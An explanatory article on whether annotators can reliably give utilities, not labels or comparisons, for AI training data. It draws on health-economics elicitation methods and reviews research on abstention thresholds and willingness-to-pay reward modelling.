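# Can annotators reliably supply utilities instead of labels for AI training data?

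## What a utility says that a label does not

Companies that build AI models pay people, called annotators, to judge examples, and use those judgments to train and test the models. Annotators usually mark which answer to a question is right or pick the better of two answers. Some researchers have proposed asking them instead for utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each possible answer would be.

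Health economists have for decades asked patients and members of the public to assign utilities to states of illness, so that health services can compare treatments with very different benefits. They have also checked how much the numbers change when they repeat or reword a question. That experience is directly relevant to whether annotators could do the same for AI training data.

### Four ways to record a judgment

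Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The correct answer is no, because combining the drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. An annotator could record a judgment about this question in four ways.

A label records which answer or category is correct, such as "no". A soft label gives a probability for each option, so an annotator who is fairly sure might put 0.8 on "no" and 0.2 on "yes". The extra detail can help a model learn. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) reports that, in a test on image categories, annotators' own probabilities for the two most likely categories made better training data than an even split between those two.

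Comparisons are ordinal data, meaning that they record the order in which a person ranks two or more answers but not how much the person prefers one to another. For a question about warfarin, most annotators would put the correct answer first, "I don't know" second and the wrong answer last. The order would be the same for a question about the year a little-known band released its first album, even though a wrong answer about warfarin could put someone in hospital and a wrong answer about the album would do almost no harm.

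A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Utilities are cardinal, so they give the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. An annotator might rate "I don't know" close to the correct answer for the warfarin question, since the person will probably ask a pharmacist, but close to the wrong answer for the album question, since neither response helps much or does any harm.

| Record | Warfarin question | Album question |
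|---|---|---|
| Label | "No" | "1987" |
| Soft label | "No" 0.8, "yes" 0.2 | "1987" 0.6, "1988" 0.4 |
| Comparison | Correct, then "I don't know", then wrong | Correct, then "I don't know", then wrong |
| Utility | Correct 1, "I don't know" 0.9, wrong 0 | Correct 1, "I don't know" 0.2, wrong 0 |

Soft labels and utilities are easy to confuse because both are often numbers between 0 and 1. A soft label expresses how likely an answer is to be true, while a utility expresses how good or bad the result of giving that answer would be. An annotator can be certain that the answer is "no" and still have little idea how bad a mistaken "yes" would be. Making a good decision under uncertainty requires both probabilities and utilities.

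### Expected utility, and why the zero and the unit are free

The standard rule for combining utilities with probabilities is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if by this rule. The person must be able to rank any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no probability could offset it. Finally, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options must not change which one they prefer.

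In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert says developers rely on the theorem when they give each answer a single score. Lambert then argues that essentially none of its conditions hold for annotators, whose preferences drift over time, depend on how a question frames the choice, and can be circular when the material is complex, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

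Even when the conditions hold, the theorem does not determine a single set of numbers. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves every choice the same. The textbook chapter *Preference* explains that temperature scales work this way too. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice the first. Changing the scale does preserve the ratio between differences. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and the same is true when both are measured in Fahrenheit.

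For the same reason, it is meaningless to call one answer "twice as good" as another, but the differences between utilities can be compared this way. In the warfarin example, the step from a wrong answer to "I don't know" is nine times as large as the step from "I don't know" to a correct answer.

The free choice of zero and unit also means that an annotator's utilities for different questions may not be comparable. In the table above, wrong answers about warfarin and about the album both have a utility of 0, although they are plainly not equally harmful, because each question's scale runs from its own worst outcome to its own best. These utilities are enough to decide whether a model should answer a given question, but not whether fixing a mistake on one question is worth a poorer answer on another. For that, the annotator would have to place both questions on a common scale, such as money.

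### When a model should answer "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer has a utility of 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" *u*. If the model answers and has probability *p* of being right, its expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. If it abstains, the utility is *u*. So the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *u*. With *u* at 0.9 for the warfarin question, a model with an 85% chance of being right should abstain. With *u* at 0.2 for the album question, a model with a 30% chance should answer.

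*u* is therefore the chance of a correct answer at which a person would be equally happy to hear the model's answer or "I don't know". *Utilities* (2025), a chapter of course notes on machine learning, applies the same idea to outcomes in general. It sets the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, and places every other outcome by finding the gamble between those two that a person would accept in exchange for it. Several of the questions researchers use to obtain utilities are versions of this method.

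AI researchers more often write the preference as a penalty for mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests should tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9. (For a threshold of 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

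Scoring a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a mistake −9 expresses the same preference as scoring them 1, 0.9 and 0, although it looks far harsher. Multiplying 1, 0.9 and 0 by ten and subtracting nine gives 1, 0 and −9. If a mistake loses *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the utility of abstaining on the 0-to-1 scale is *u* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

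Other researchers have chosen different zeros and units. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t* for a mistake. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake. On a scale where a mistake is 0 and a correct answer is 1, that puts "I don't know" at 0.7.

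| Scoring rule | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Equivalent *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Kalai and colleagues, threshold 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| Terven and colleagues, threshold 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| *I-CALM* | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the most common rule in practice. A test that gives a point for matching the label and nothing otherwise scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake, so a guess is always worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. A developer who collects only labels and scores answers by them still chooses utilities, because this rule sets *u* to 0 for every question, including the one about warfarin.

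Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm a mistake would do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would rather state a threshold openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Annotators' utilities are another possible basis for choosing *u*.

To decide well, a model needs calibrated probabilities as well as a well-chosen *u*. Calibrated means that answers it rates at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which answers from Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to release. On one set of trivia questions, the system answered more often than a simpler confidence filter did (30.9% of questions against 20.2%) and was wrong less often when it answered (14.5% against 23.0%). On a second set of questions, it scored worse than a system that always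 abstains.

The choice of unit also matters in training, because multiplying all the rewards for a question by the same factor changes how strongly that question affects the model, even though the best decision stays the same. He, He and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they trained a single model to follow whatever threshold a user puts in the prompt. The penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so questions with high thresholds can dominate training. They gradually shrank the rewards for those questions during training, which does not change the confidence level at which answering becomes the better choice. When they then raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it did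 answer rose from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore responded to the threshold, but its accuracy was still below the 90% required at the highest setting.

### How human judgments enter training

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a clear explanation, often have no single correct answer to use as a label. For these tasks, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators first judge a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model to those judgments, so that it can score outputs no annotator has seen. Finally, they train the policy, the model that produces the answers, to get high scores from the reward model.

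*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward model can be trained on human comparisons with very little human effort. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. Each choice took three to five seconds. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

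The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, the formula places A about 1.1 points above B. At 90% the gap is about 2.2 points, and at 99% about 4.6. The zero point is arbitrary here too, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the gap, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to average zero. The unit comes from how often people choose one answer over the other. The Bradley-Terry model produces cardinal scores from ordinal data, and this is sound only if the frequency of a choice reflects how much better the chosen answer is.

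Annotators often give more detail than the training uses. According to Lambert, early data collection for Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale, from one answer being far better to the other being far better. Almost everyone reduces such replies to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training. Developers also pool many people's replies, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes fitting a single reward model to pooled judgments as standard. If annotators supplied utilities, developers could fit the reward model to the numbers directly, but any error in the numbers could then pass into the reward model and from there into the policy.

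### Three questions and four views

Whether annotators can reliably supply utilities depends on whether they have a utility to report, whether they report it consistently, and whether the report is good enough to train on.

Consistency is not a reliable sign that an annotator's reports reflect a real judgment. An annotator who has never thought about the harm of bad drug advice might set the slider for *u* to 0.5 every time because that is the middle. Those reports would be perfectly consistent. Another annotator might have a firm view near 0.9 but enter 0.85 on Monday and 0.95 on Thursday. Those reports are inconsistent, but their average matches the annotator's view.

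How much an annotator's error matters depends on how developers use the number. Suppose the true *u* is 0.90 and the annotator reports 0.95. A model that follows the report will wrongly abstain only when its chance of being right is between 0.90 and 0.95. But if developers convert *u* into a penalty for mistakes, the same error raises that penalty from 9 points to 19.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for the data that developers collect now. They point out that the usual method assumes that each person has a preference, that the annotation task captures it, and that combining many people's replies recovers the truth. Researchers have mostly questioned the third assumption rather than the first two.

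Four views on what to ask of annotators follow from different answers to these questions:

- Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should collect utilities, because a comparison records the repair of a dangerous medical error and a small improvement in style as the same single win.
- Christiano and colleagues preferred to ask only for comparisons, which they found easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains and just as useful for learning what people want.
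- Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no settled preference to report, so developers should check whether a reply reflects one before they train on it.
- Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found in two applications that it was better to leave utilities out of training altogether and apply them afterwards to the model's predictions.

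## How people are asked for utilities

Few people could say offhand that "I don't know" is worth 0.9 of a correct answer, so most elicitation methods ask people to choose between two options. The interviewer changes one option after each reply until the person no longer prefers either. A formula then converts this point of indifference into a utility.

Health economists, who developed several of these methods, usually set death at 0 and full health at 1. They multiply a health state's utility by the years a patient spends in it, which puts longer life and relief from pain on one scale.

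### Standard gamble

In a standard gamble, a person can stay in an imperfect state of health for certain or accept a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. The interviewer varies the treatment's chance of success, *p*, until the person is indifferent between the two options. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014) gives the example of someone who is indifferent when *p* is 0.8. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The person finds the illness as good as the gamble, so the illness also has a utility of 0.8, and in general its utility equals *p*.

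Interviewers often search for *p* by "ping-pong", alternating between high and low chances so that the range narrows from both ends. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients first considered a 100% chance of perfect health and then a 0% chance, while a board displayed the odds. *Estimating utility weights and quality-adjusted life year loss*, a Korean study, started at 50% and moved in steps of five percentage points, so it could measure utilities only to the nearest 0.05. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* allowed steps of one percentage point and showed the risk of death by blacking out some of 100 faces.

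Some people struggle to complete a ping-pong search. For *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel*, researchers instead started with a low chance of success and raised it step by step. Their website also blocked contradictory replies, such as accepting the gamble and then refusing it at better odds.

The formula is right if people choose by expected utility. Because the method comes from expected utility theory, *Population preference values for treatment outcomes in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia* calls it the only technique consistent with the theory's axioms. But a person who dislikes gambling might refuse the treatment until the chance of success reaches 0.9, even if they would otherwise value the illness at 0.8. Wiedermann and Frick note that critics think the result measures attitude to risk more than utility.

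### Time trade-off

In the time trade-off, people consider giving up years of life instead of accepting a risk. In *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine two lives. Life A was ten years in full health and Life B was ten years with a described set of health problems, each followed by death. The interviewer then changed the length of Life A until the two seemed equally good.

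In Wiedermann and Frick's example, a person judges 7 years in full health equal to 10 years with frequent headaches, so the utility of living with the headaches is 7/10, or 0.7. In general, the utility is *x*/*n*, where *x* is the number of healthy years the person judges equal to *n* years of illness.

Peacock, Misajon and colleagues (2008), in *Vision and Quality of Life*, showed people the trade with a black strip, representing death, that slid along a bar of years. They set the total, *n*, at ten years because some people find 20 or 30 more years unrealistic at their age, and many refuse to give up any time when the total is only a year or two.

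The choices usually follow a fixed order. In *Time to tweak the TTO*, respondents first chose between ten years with the illness and ten healthy years, then between ten years with the illness and no years at all. Those who preferred no years considered the illness worse than death. For everyone else, the third choice offered five healthy years, and later choices changed the implied utility in steps of 0.1 or 0.05.

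States worse than death need a second question. Janssen and colleagues added ten healthy years to Life B before the ten years of illness. Suppose a person finds this life equal to six healthy years and then death. They would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten years of illness, so the utility of the illness is (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4.

Dividing *x* by *n* is correct only if people value every future year equally. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula, *L*(*x*)/*L*(10), where *L* is the value a person places on a life of a given length. Suppose the person with headaches cares 5% less about each year than about the one before. To them, seven years are worth about 6.03 times as much as the first year, and ten years about 8.02 times as much. The true utility of the headaches is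 6.03/8.02, or about 0.75, but *x*/*n* gives 0.7. Most of the 150 British participants in the study discounted future years.

### Rating scale

With a rating scale, people give a number directly, without a search for the point at which they are indifferent between options. In the version that Peacock and colleagues describe, people imagine living with a condition and rate it from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect health and 0 is death or the worst state they can imagine. Other researchers ask people to mark a line 100 millimetres long. If the ends of the scale are death and full health, the utility is the rating divided by 100, so a person who puts frequent headaches at 70 gives them a utility of 0.7.

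Marks on the line can be read as utilities only if equal distances stand for equal differences in how good the health states are. Going from 20 to 30 must be as large an improvement as going from 80 to 90. Nothing in the question prompts people to check this, because they give up nothing and take no risk when they move the mark. The bottom of the scale can also differ between people, since each has their own idea of the worst imaginable health. Wiedermann and Frick conclude that researchers should treat the marks as ordinal data.

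Rating scales remain popular because they are quick. Peacock and colleagues would have had to ask each person 35 time trade-off questions to value every level of their eyesight questionnaire, which they considered too many. Instead, they used time trade-offs for the worst levels and rating scales for the levels in between, then converted the ratings into time trade-off values with a formula from earlier work.

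### Person trade-off

In a person trade-off, people decide for others. Wiedermann and Frick describe a choice between a programme that gives 100 healthy people another year of life and one that cures people of a chronic condition. The interviewer varies the number cured, *N*, until the programmes seem equally worthwhile. If each cure lasts a year, it gains 1 − *u*, where *u* is the utility of living with the condition. Then 100 = *N* × (1 − *u*), so *u* = 1 − 100/*N*. A person who considers 400 cures equal to the 100 extra years gives the condition a utility of 0.75.

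Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, used the method to compare health gains of different sizes in an online survey of 500 Chinese adults. One series began with a choice between 5 people gaining 20 years each and 5 people gaining 10 years each. Respondents who chose the 20-year gain then compared it with 100 people gaining 10 years each. If they switched, the survey cut the 100 to 50 and kept halving the remaining range until it spanned about five people. The respondent then named an exact number.

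The formula assumes that benefits add up across people and that it doesn't matter who receives them. Five people gaining 20 years would then be worth as much as ten people gaining 10. Fang and colleagues found that 79% of respondents did not choose in line with these assumptions. When gains were below about 4.6 years per person, respondents tended to prefer small gains for many people, and above that, large gains for a few. So their replies reflected views about fair distribution as well as the value of the gain to each person.

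### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay, which uses money as the scale, is the method Whitfill and Slocum chose for AI training data. Their annotators saw a prompt with two responses and stated how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This amount, *w*, equals *r*(better) − *r*(worse), where *r* is the utility of a response. Whitfill and Slocum propose training a reward model so that the differences between its scores match the stated amounts as closely as possible.

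In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the better one was a full answer. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative. Five annotators valued more than 25,000 pairs without any money changing hands, and reported that valuing a pair took roughly 6–10% longer than simply picking the better response.

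The formula assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator, so a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. Even if this holds for each annotator, a dollar may matter more to a poor annotator than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This puts generous and frugal annotators on the same scale, but it could also hide real differences. If one annotator received mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, the division would make the two sets of improvements look equally important.

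### Asking about "I don't know"

The standard gamble can be applied almost unchanged to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. The annotator chooses between a model that always replies "I don't know" and a model that always answers and is right with probability *p*. The annotator prefers the model that abstains when *p* is 50% and the model that answers when *p* is 99%. At 80% they still prefer the model that abstains. At 90% they have no preference, so the utility of "I don't know" is 0.9.

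That number is also the confidence threshold for answering. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) now write their scoring rule in the same form, with 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. They note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A standard gamble is one way to find a suitable *t* for each kind of question.

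Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule of answering only above a set probability to a 1970 paper by Chow. In medicine, *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments* describes how guideline developers can use utilities from gambles, time trade-offs or rating scales to set thresholds for judging benefits against harms.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, sets the threshold at 80% by giving 1 point for a correct answer and taking off 4 for a wrong one. The health example has the same trade-off when the gamble is at 0.8. Compared with staying ill, a cure gains 0.2 and death loses 0.8, four times as much.

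Developers who want only the threshold don't need to assume that the annotator follows expected utility, since the annotator gives the threshold directly when answering the gamble question. The assumption matters when they use 0.9 for something else, such as a reward in training. A cautious annotator may still set the threshold higher than a developer would want, because a 90% chance of a correct answer is a gamble for one patient, while a model that answers the same question for 10,000 people will give about 9,000 of them the right answer.

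A question about many users would better reflect the developer's position. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* asked people to choose for themselves in a medical gamble and, as policymakers, to choose between equal outcomes for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others. The table below shows this approach and the other methods applied to the warfarin question, with invented replies from one annotator.

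| Method | Question | Reply | Utility of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | How likely must the model be to answer correctly before you prefer an answer? | 90% | 0.9 |
| Choice for many users | If the model answers 1,000 people, how many must get a correct answer for this to be as good as telling them all "I don't know"? | 900 | 900/1,000 = 0.9 |
| Willingness to pay | What would you pay to replace a wrong answer with "I don't know", and "I don't know" with a correct answer? | $9 and $1 | 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 |
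| Rating scale | Where is "I don't know" on a line from wrong (0) to correct (100)? | 70 | 0.7, if the intervals are equal |

The annotator's mark of 70 on the rating scale can't be read as a 70% confidence threshold, because the question was not about probability. Another annotator who also wanted 90% confidence might mark 95, or 50. A developer who used the marks as thresholds would give these two annotators very different models, although they want the same one. To convert marks into thresholds, the developer would have to ask some annotators both kinds of question and compare their answers, much as Peacock and colleagues did for eyesight.

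The time trade-off has no obvious equivalent in annotation, because an answer to a question has no duration that the annotator could shorten.

Asking annotators how much they would pay for a better answer also measures how much each question matters, which the gamble does not. Suppose the annotator would pay 2 cents to replace a wrong release date for the album with "I don't know", and another 8 cents for the correct date. The utility of "I don't know" is then 0.2, the same as a gamble would give. But we also learn that getting a correct answer instead of a wrong one is worth 10 cents for the album and $10 for the warfarin question. A developer could use that ratio to decide which mistakes to fix first.

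Finding the right threshold does not make a model follow it. Moon put the rule in the prompts of 12 versions of small open models. When *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the models abstained on an average of 5.5 percentage points fewer questions, although the rule called for more abstentions. Moon then told the models always to answer and released an answer only if a separate estimate of its chance of being right was above *t*. This method released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The estimates came from the models' own judgments of their answers, which Moon adjusted using questions with known answers, so this approach still needs labels.

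### From health interviews to annotation

The arithmetic of these methods does not depend on health, and the ends of the scale do not have to be death and full health. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, interviewers offered women a choice between a guaranteed "good" breast reconstruction and a gamble that would produce either an excellent one or a poor one. They might begin with a 95% chance of the excellent result and then lower it to 90%. Replacing "excellent", "good" and "poor" with "correct", "I don't know" and "wrong" gives the gamble about warfarin.

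The working conditions are much harder to copy. Participants in Lang and colleagues' study spoke to a trained interviewer by video for up to an hour and valued seven health states. Participants in Janssen and colleagues' study valued ten, after practising on life in a wheelchair. For each state, they typically made seven choices and took 68 seconds. Even so, 60% said it was difficult to decide exactly when the two lives were equal.

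Christiano and colleagues' contractors, by contrast, needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips. Collecting Whitfill and Slocum's 25,000 judgments at 68 seconds each would take about 470 hours, with an interviewer present throughout.

Removing the interviewer saves money but can change how people behave. Janssen and colleagues compared their interviews with an earlier internet study, in which people typically stopped after four choices and 17 seconds. Many valued even mild conditions at 0, the value for death. The internet study used a different version of the time trade-off, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers concluded that many people had rushed through a confusing task. Wiedermann and Frick advise against using gambles, time trade-offs or person trade-offs in paper questionnaires, because finding the point of indifference on their own seems too complicated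 for most people.

Simpler versions can run online. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* (Crump, Lau and colleagues, 2018) put a rating scale, a time trade-off and a standard gamble into a web survey that took pilot participants 12 to 18 minutes. For the time trade-off, participants moved a slider to show how many healthy years they would accept in place of 60 years of illness. For the gamble, the survey started with a certainty of health and lowered the chance of health until participants changed their choice. All 144 participants completed the rating scale, 97% the gamble and 76% the time trade-off. But completing a task did not ensure meaningful replies, since at most half of the participants on any method put the four health states in the expected order, from perfect health to the worst.

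Health researchers also limit how many things people must value. The questionnaire that Janssen and colleagues used describes health by five levels of problems in each of five areas, such as mobility and pain. Each person values only a few of the 3,125 possible combinations, and researchers estimate the rest with a statistical model. A reward model similarly scores answers that no annotator has seen. But health descriptions have a fixed format and state the outcome, such as "severe pain", whereas an annotator who reads a chatbot's reply about warfarin must first work out what would happen to someone who followed it. If they don't know that the drug combination can cause serious bleeding, the utility they give will be wrong, even if the interview is perfect.

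Health researchers have often used easier questions when surveying more people. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the first large set of global weights for disease severity came from ten health experts, who valued 483 states. After criticism that so few experts should not decide for the world, later versions used replies from more than 60,000 members of the public. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* describes a European study with the same approach, in which participants compared pairs of health states and chose between health programmes. The researchers then calculated cardinal values from these choices, as in best-worst scaling.

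Annotators also differ from most health respondents in whose interests they represent. A person answering a time trade-off question imagines their own remaining years, while an annotator usually judges an answer that someone else will read, for a company with its own idea of a good answer. Whitfill and Slocum want to measure the developer's preference, yet they ask annotators how much they would personally pay. An annotator with no interest in data structures might pay nothing for a perfect explanation of them. To get a useful number, the developer has to tell annotators whether to answer for themselves, for a typical user or for the company.

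## The case for collecting utilities from annotators

Training that improves a model's answers to some questions can worsen its answers to others, so a developer has to decide which improvements justify the losses. Supporters of collecting utilities argue that comparisons don't contain the information needed for that decision. Whitfill and Slocum give the fullest version of the argument, with a proof, a dataset and three training experiments.

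### Why comparisons can select the wrong model

Their main example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical recommendation, which is worth 100 units of utility. Model B does better on the other two prompts, but only in spelling and style, and each improvement is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A provides more utility, by 100 to 0.4. A developer who counted wins would release B, which still gives the dangerous advice.

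Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can avoid this problem in every case if its only data are comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a hospital and a publisher must each choose between two models, one better on a medical prompt and the other better on a copy-editing prompt. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but they want different models because the hospital cares more about the medical prompt and the publisher cares more about the copy-editing one. Their annotators would produce identical comparisons, so a method that uses only those comparisons would select the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help.

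The proof assumes that the developer's preferences between whole models meet the four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set for preferences between gambles. A developer with such preferences ranks models by expected utility, added up across all prompts. The utilities must use the same unit for every prompt, but each prompt can have its own zero. Annotators therefore need to report only the difference in utility between two answers, measured in that shared unit.

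The proof matters only when the developer faces trade-offs, because if some available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs are common, since training usually keeps a model close to its starting point. They followed 100 held-out examples through a training run on comparisons and found that the model's average score rose on the measure it was trained to improve, but its score fell on 27% of the examples.

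The proof also covers only comparisons within a prompt. A developer could instead ask annotators to compare improvements on two different prompts and say which matters more. The hospital's annotators would answer differently from the publisher's.

Finally, the proof treats each comparison as a fixed verdict. Defenders of comparisons reply that people choose the better answer more consistently when the gap is large, so how often they choose it can reveal how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two frequencies would be almost the same even though the medical choice matters more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the frequency can't be measured.

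A companion proof shows that training on willingness to pay always selects the best available model if developers have the correct amount for every pair of answers to every prompt. The proof assumes those amounts are accurate, so it shows how valuable utilities would be to a developer but not whether annotators can supply them.

### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum took the prompts and answers for their more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a set of conversations that Anthropic released. The five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. Whitfill and Slocum told them to give the highest price at which they would still be happy to buy the better answer. For some pairs, annotators instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1, and the dataset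 includes both kinds of reply.

If *w* is the stated amount and *r* the score that a reward model gives an answer, training minimises the sum of this quantity over all pairs:

(*r*(better) − *r*(worse) − *w*)²

With ordinary comparisons, every pair has the same influence at the start of training, when the model scores all answers alike. Under the squared formula, a pair's initial influence is proportional to *w*, so an improvement an annotator valued at 6.34 has about 49 times the influence of one valued at 0.13. Training also stops widening the gap between two scores once the gap matches the amount the annotator stated.

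To save computation, Whitfill and Slocum ran their experiments without a separate reward model. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. An answer's score in DPO depends on how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began. Their version puts these scores into the squared formula.

They first checked whether the amounts contained information that comparisons lack. They trained one model on amounts and another on comparisons, then used each model's scores to predict the amounts for pairs that neither had seen. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. If the amounts had been pure noise, or if comparisons already captured the strength of preferences, the two errors should have been similar. But the first model was trained to minimise this error, so part of its advantage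 could come from learning the typical size of the amounts, without learning which pairs matter most.

They also found that the amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve would predict, and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, which uses that curve. This is weak evidence, because the model uses the curve to describe the randomness in people's choices between two given answers. It doesn't predict how strongly people will feel across thousands of different pairs.

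A better test asked annotators which of two models they preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum blended the two models in proportions set by either comparisons or amounts for those prompts. A method succeeded if its blend contained more of the model that the annotator preferred. Amounts succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and comparisons in 83.3%. The methods favoured the same model in 353 cases. In the other 48, amounts succeeded 91.7% of the time and comparisons 33.3%. These two figures total more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the annotator had no preference. Comparisons were therefore usually enough, but amounts were much more likely to be right when the two methods favoured different models.

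A simulation measured the value of perfect utilities, using a reward model in place of human preferences. The reward model supplied either the exact difference in utility between two answers or only which answer was better. The language model trained on exact differences achieved a 50% higher average reward than the one trained on comparisons, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that utilities would be worth collecting even if they cost far more per item. This conclusion applies to utilities as accurate as the simulated ones, which contained no human error.

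The last experiment used the annotators' real amounts to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The first five rows of the table show how often each version favoured the better answer in a held-out pair. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important the difference between the two answers was and whether it concerned substance or style. Arena-Hard, in the last row, measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

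| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Training on amounts shifted the model's successes away from style and towards pairs that mattered more, without increasing the number of pairs it got right. But the effects are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. Across all pairs, both versions scored close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With a looser setting, training on amounts scored 65% on all pairs and training on comparisons scored 50%. With a tighter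 one, both scored 34%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, training on amounts scored 56.4% and training on comparisons scored 56.7%.

### Can a model learn the annotators' mistakes?

The most serious objection to these results is that the same annotators supplied the amounts for both training and the held-out check. If all five overvalue long answers, or don't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, a model trained on their replies would learn the same mistake and still predict their replies to new pairs well. The low error shows that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn, but that pattern may include biases all the annotators share. Stated willingness to pay has several known biases of this kind.

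The test with whole models shows that annotators' amounts fit their overall preferences, which would be unlikely if the amounts were arbitrary. But an annotator who knows nothing about warfarin would give a low amount for the safer answer and also see little reason to prefer the safer model, so the test would not detect this ignorance.

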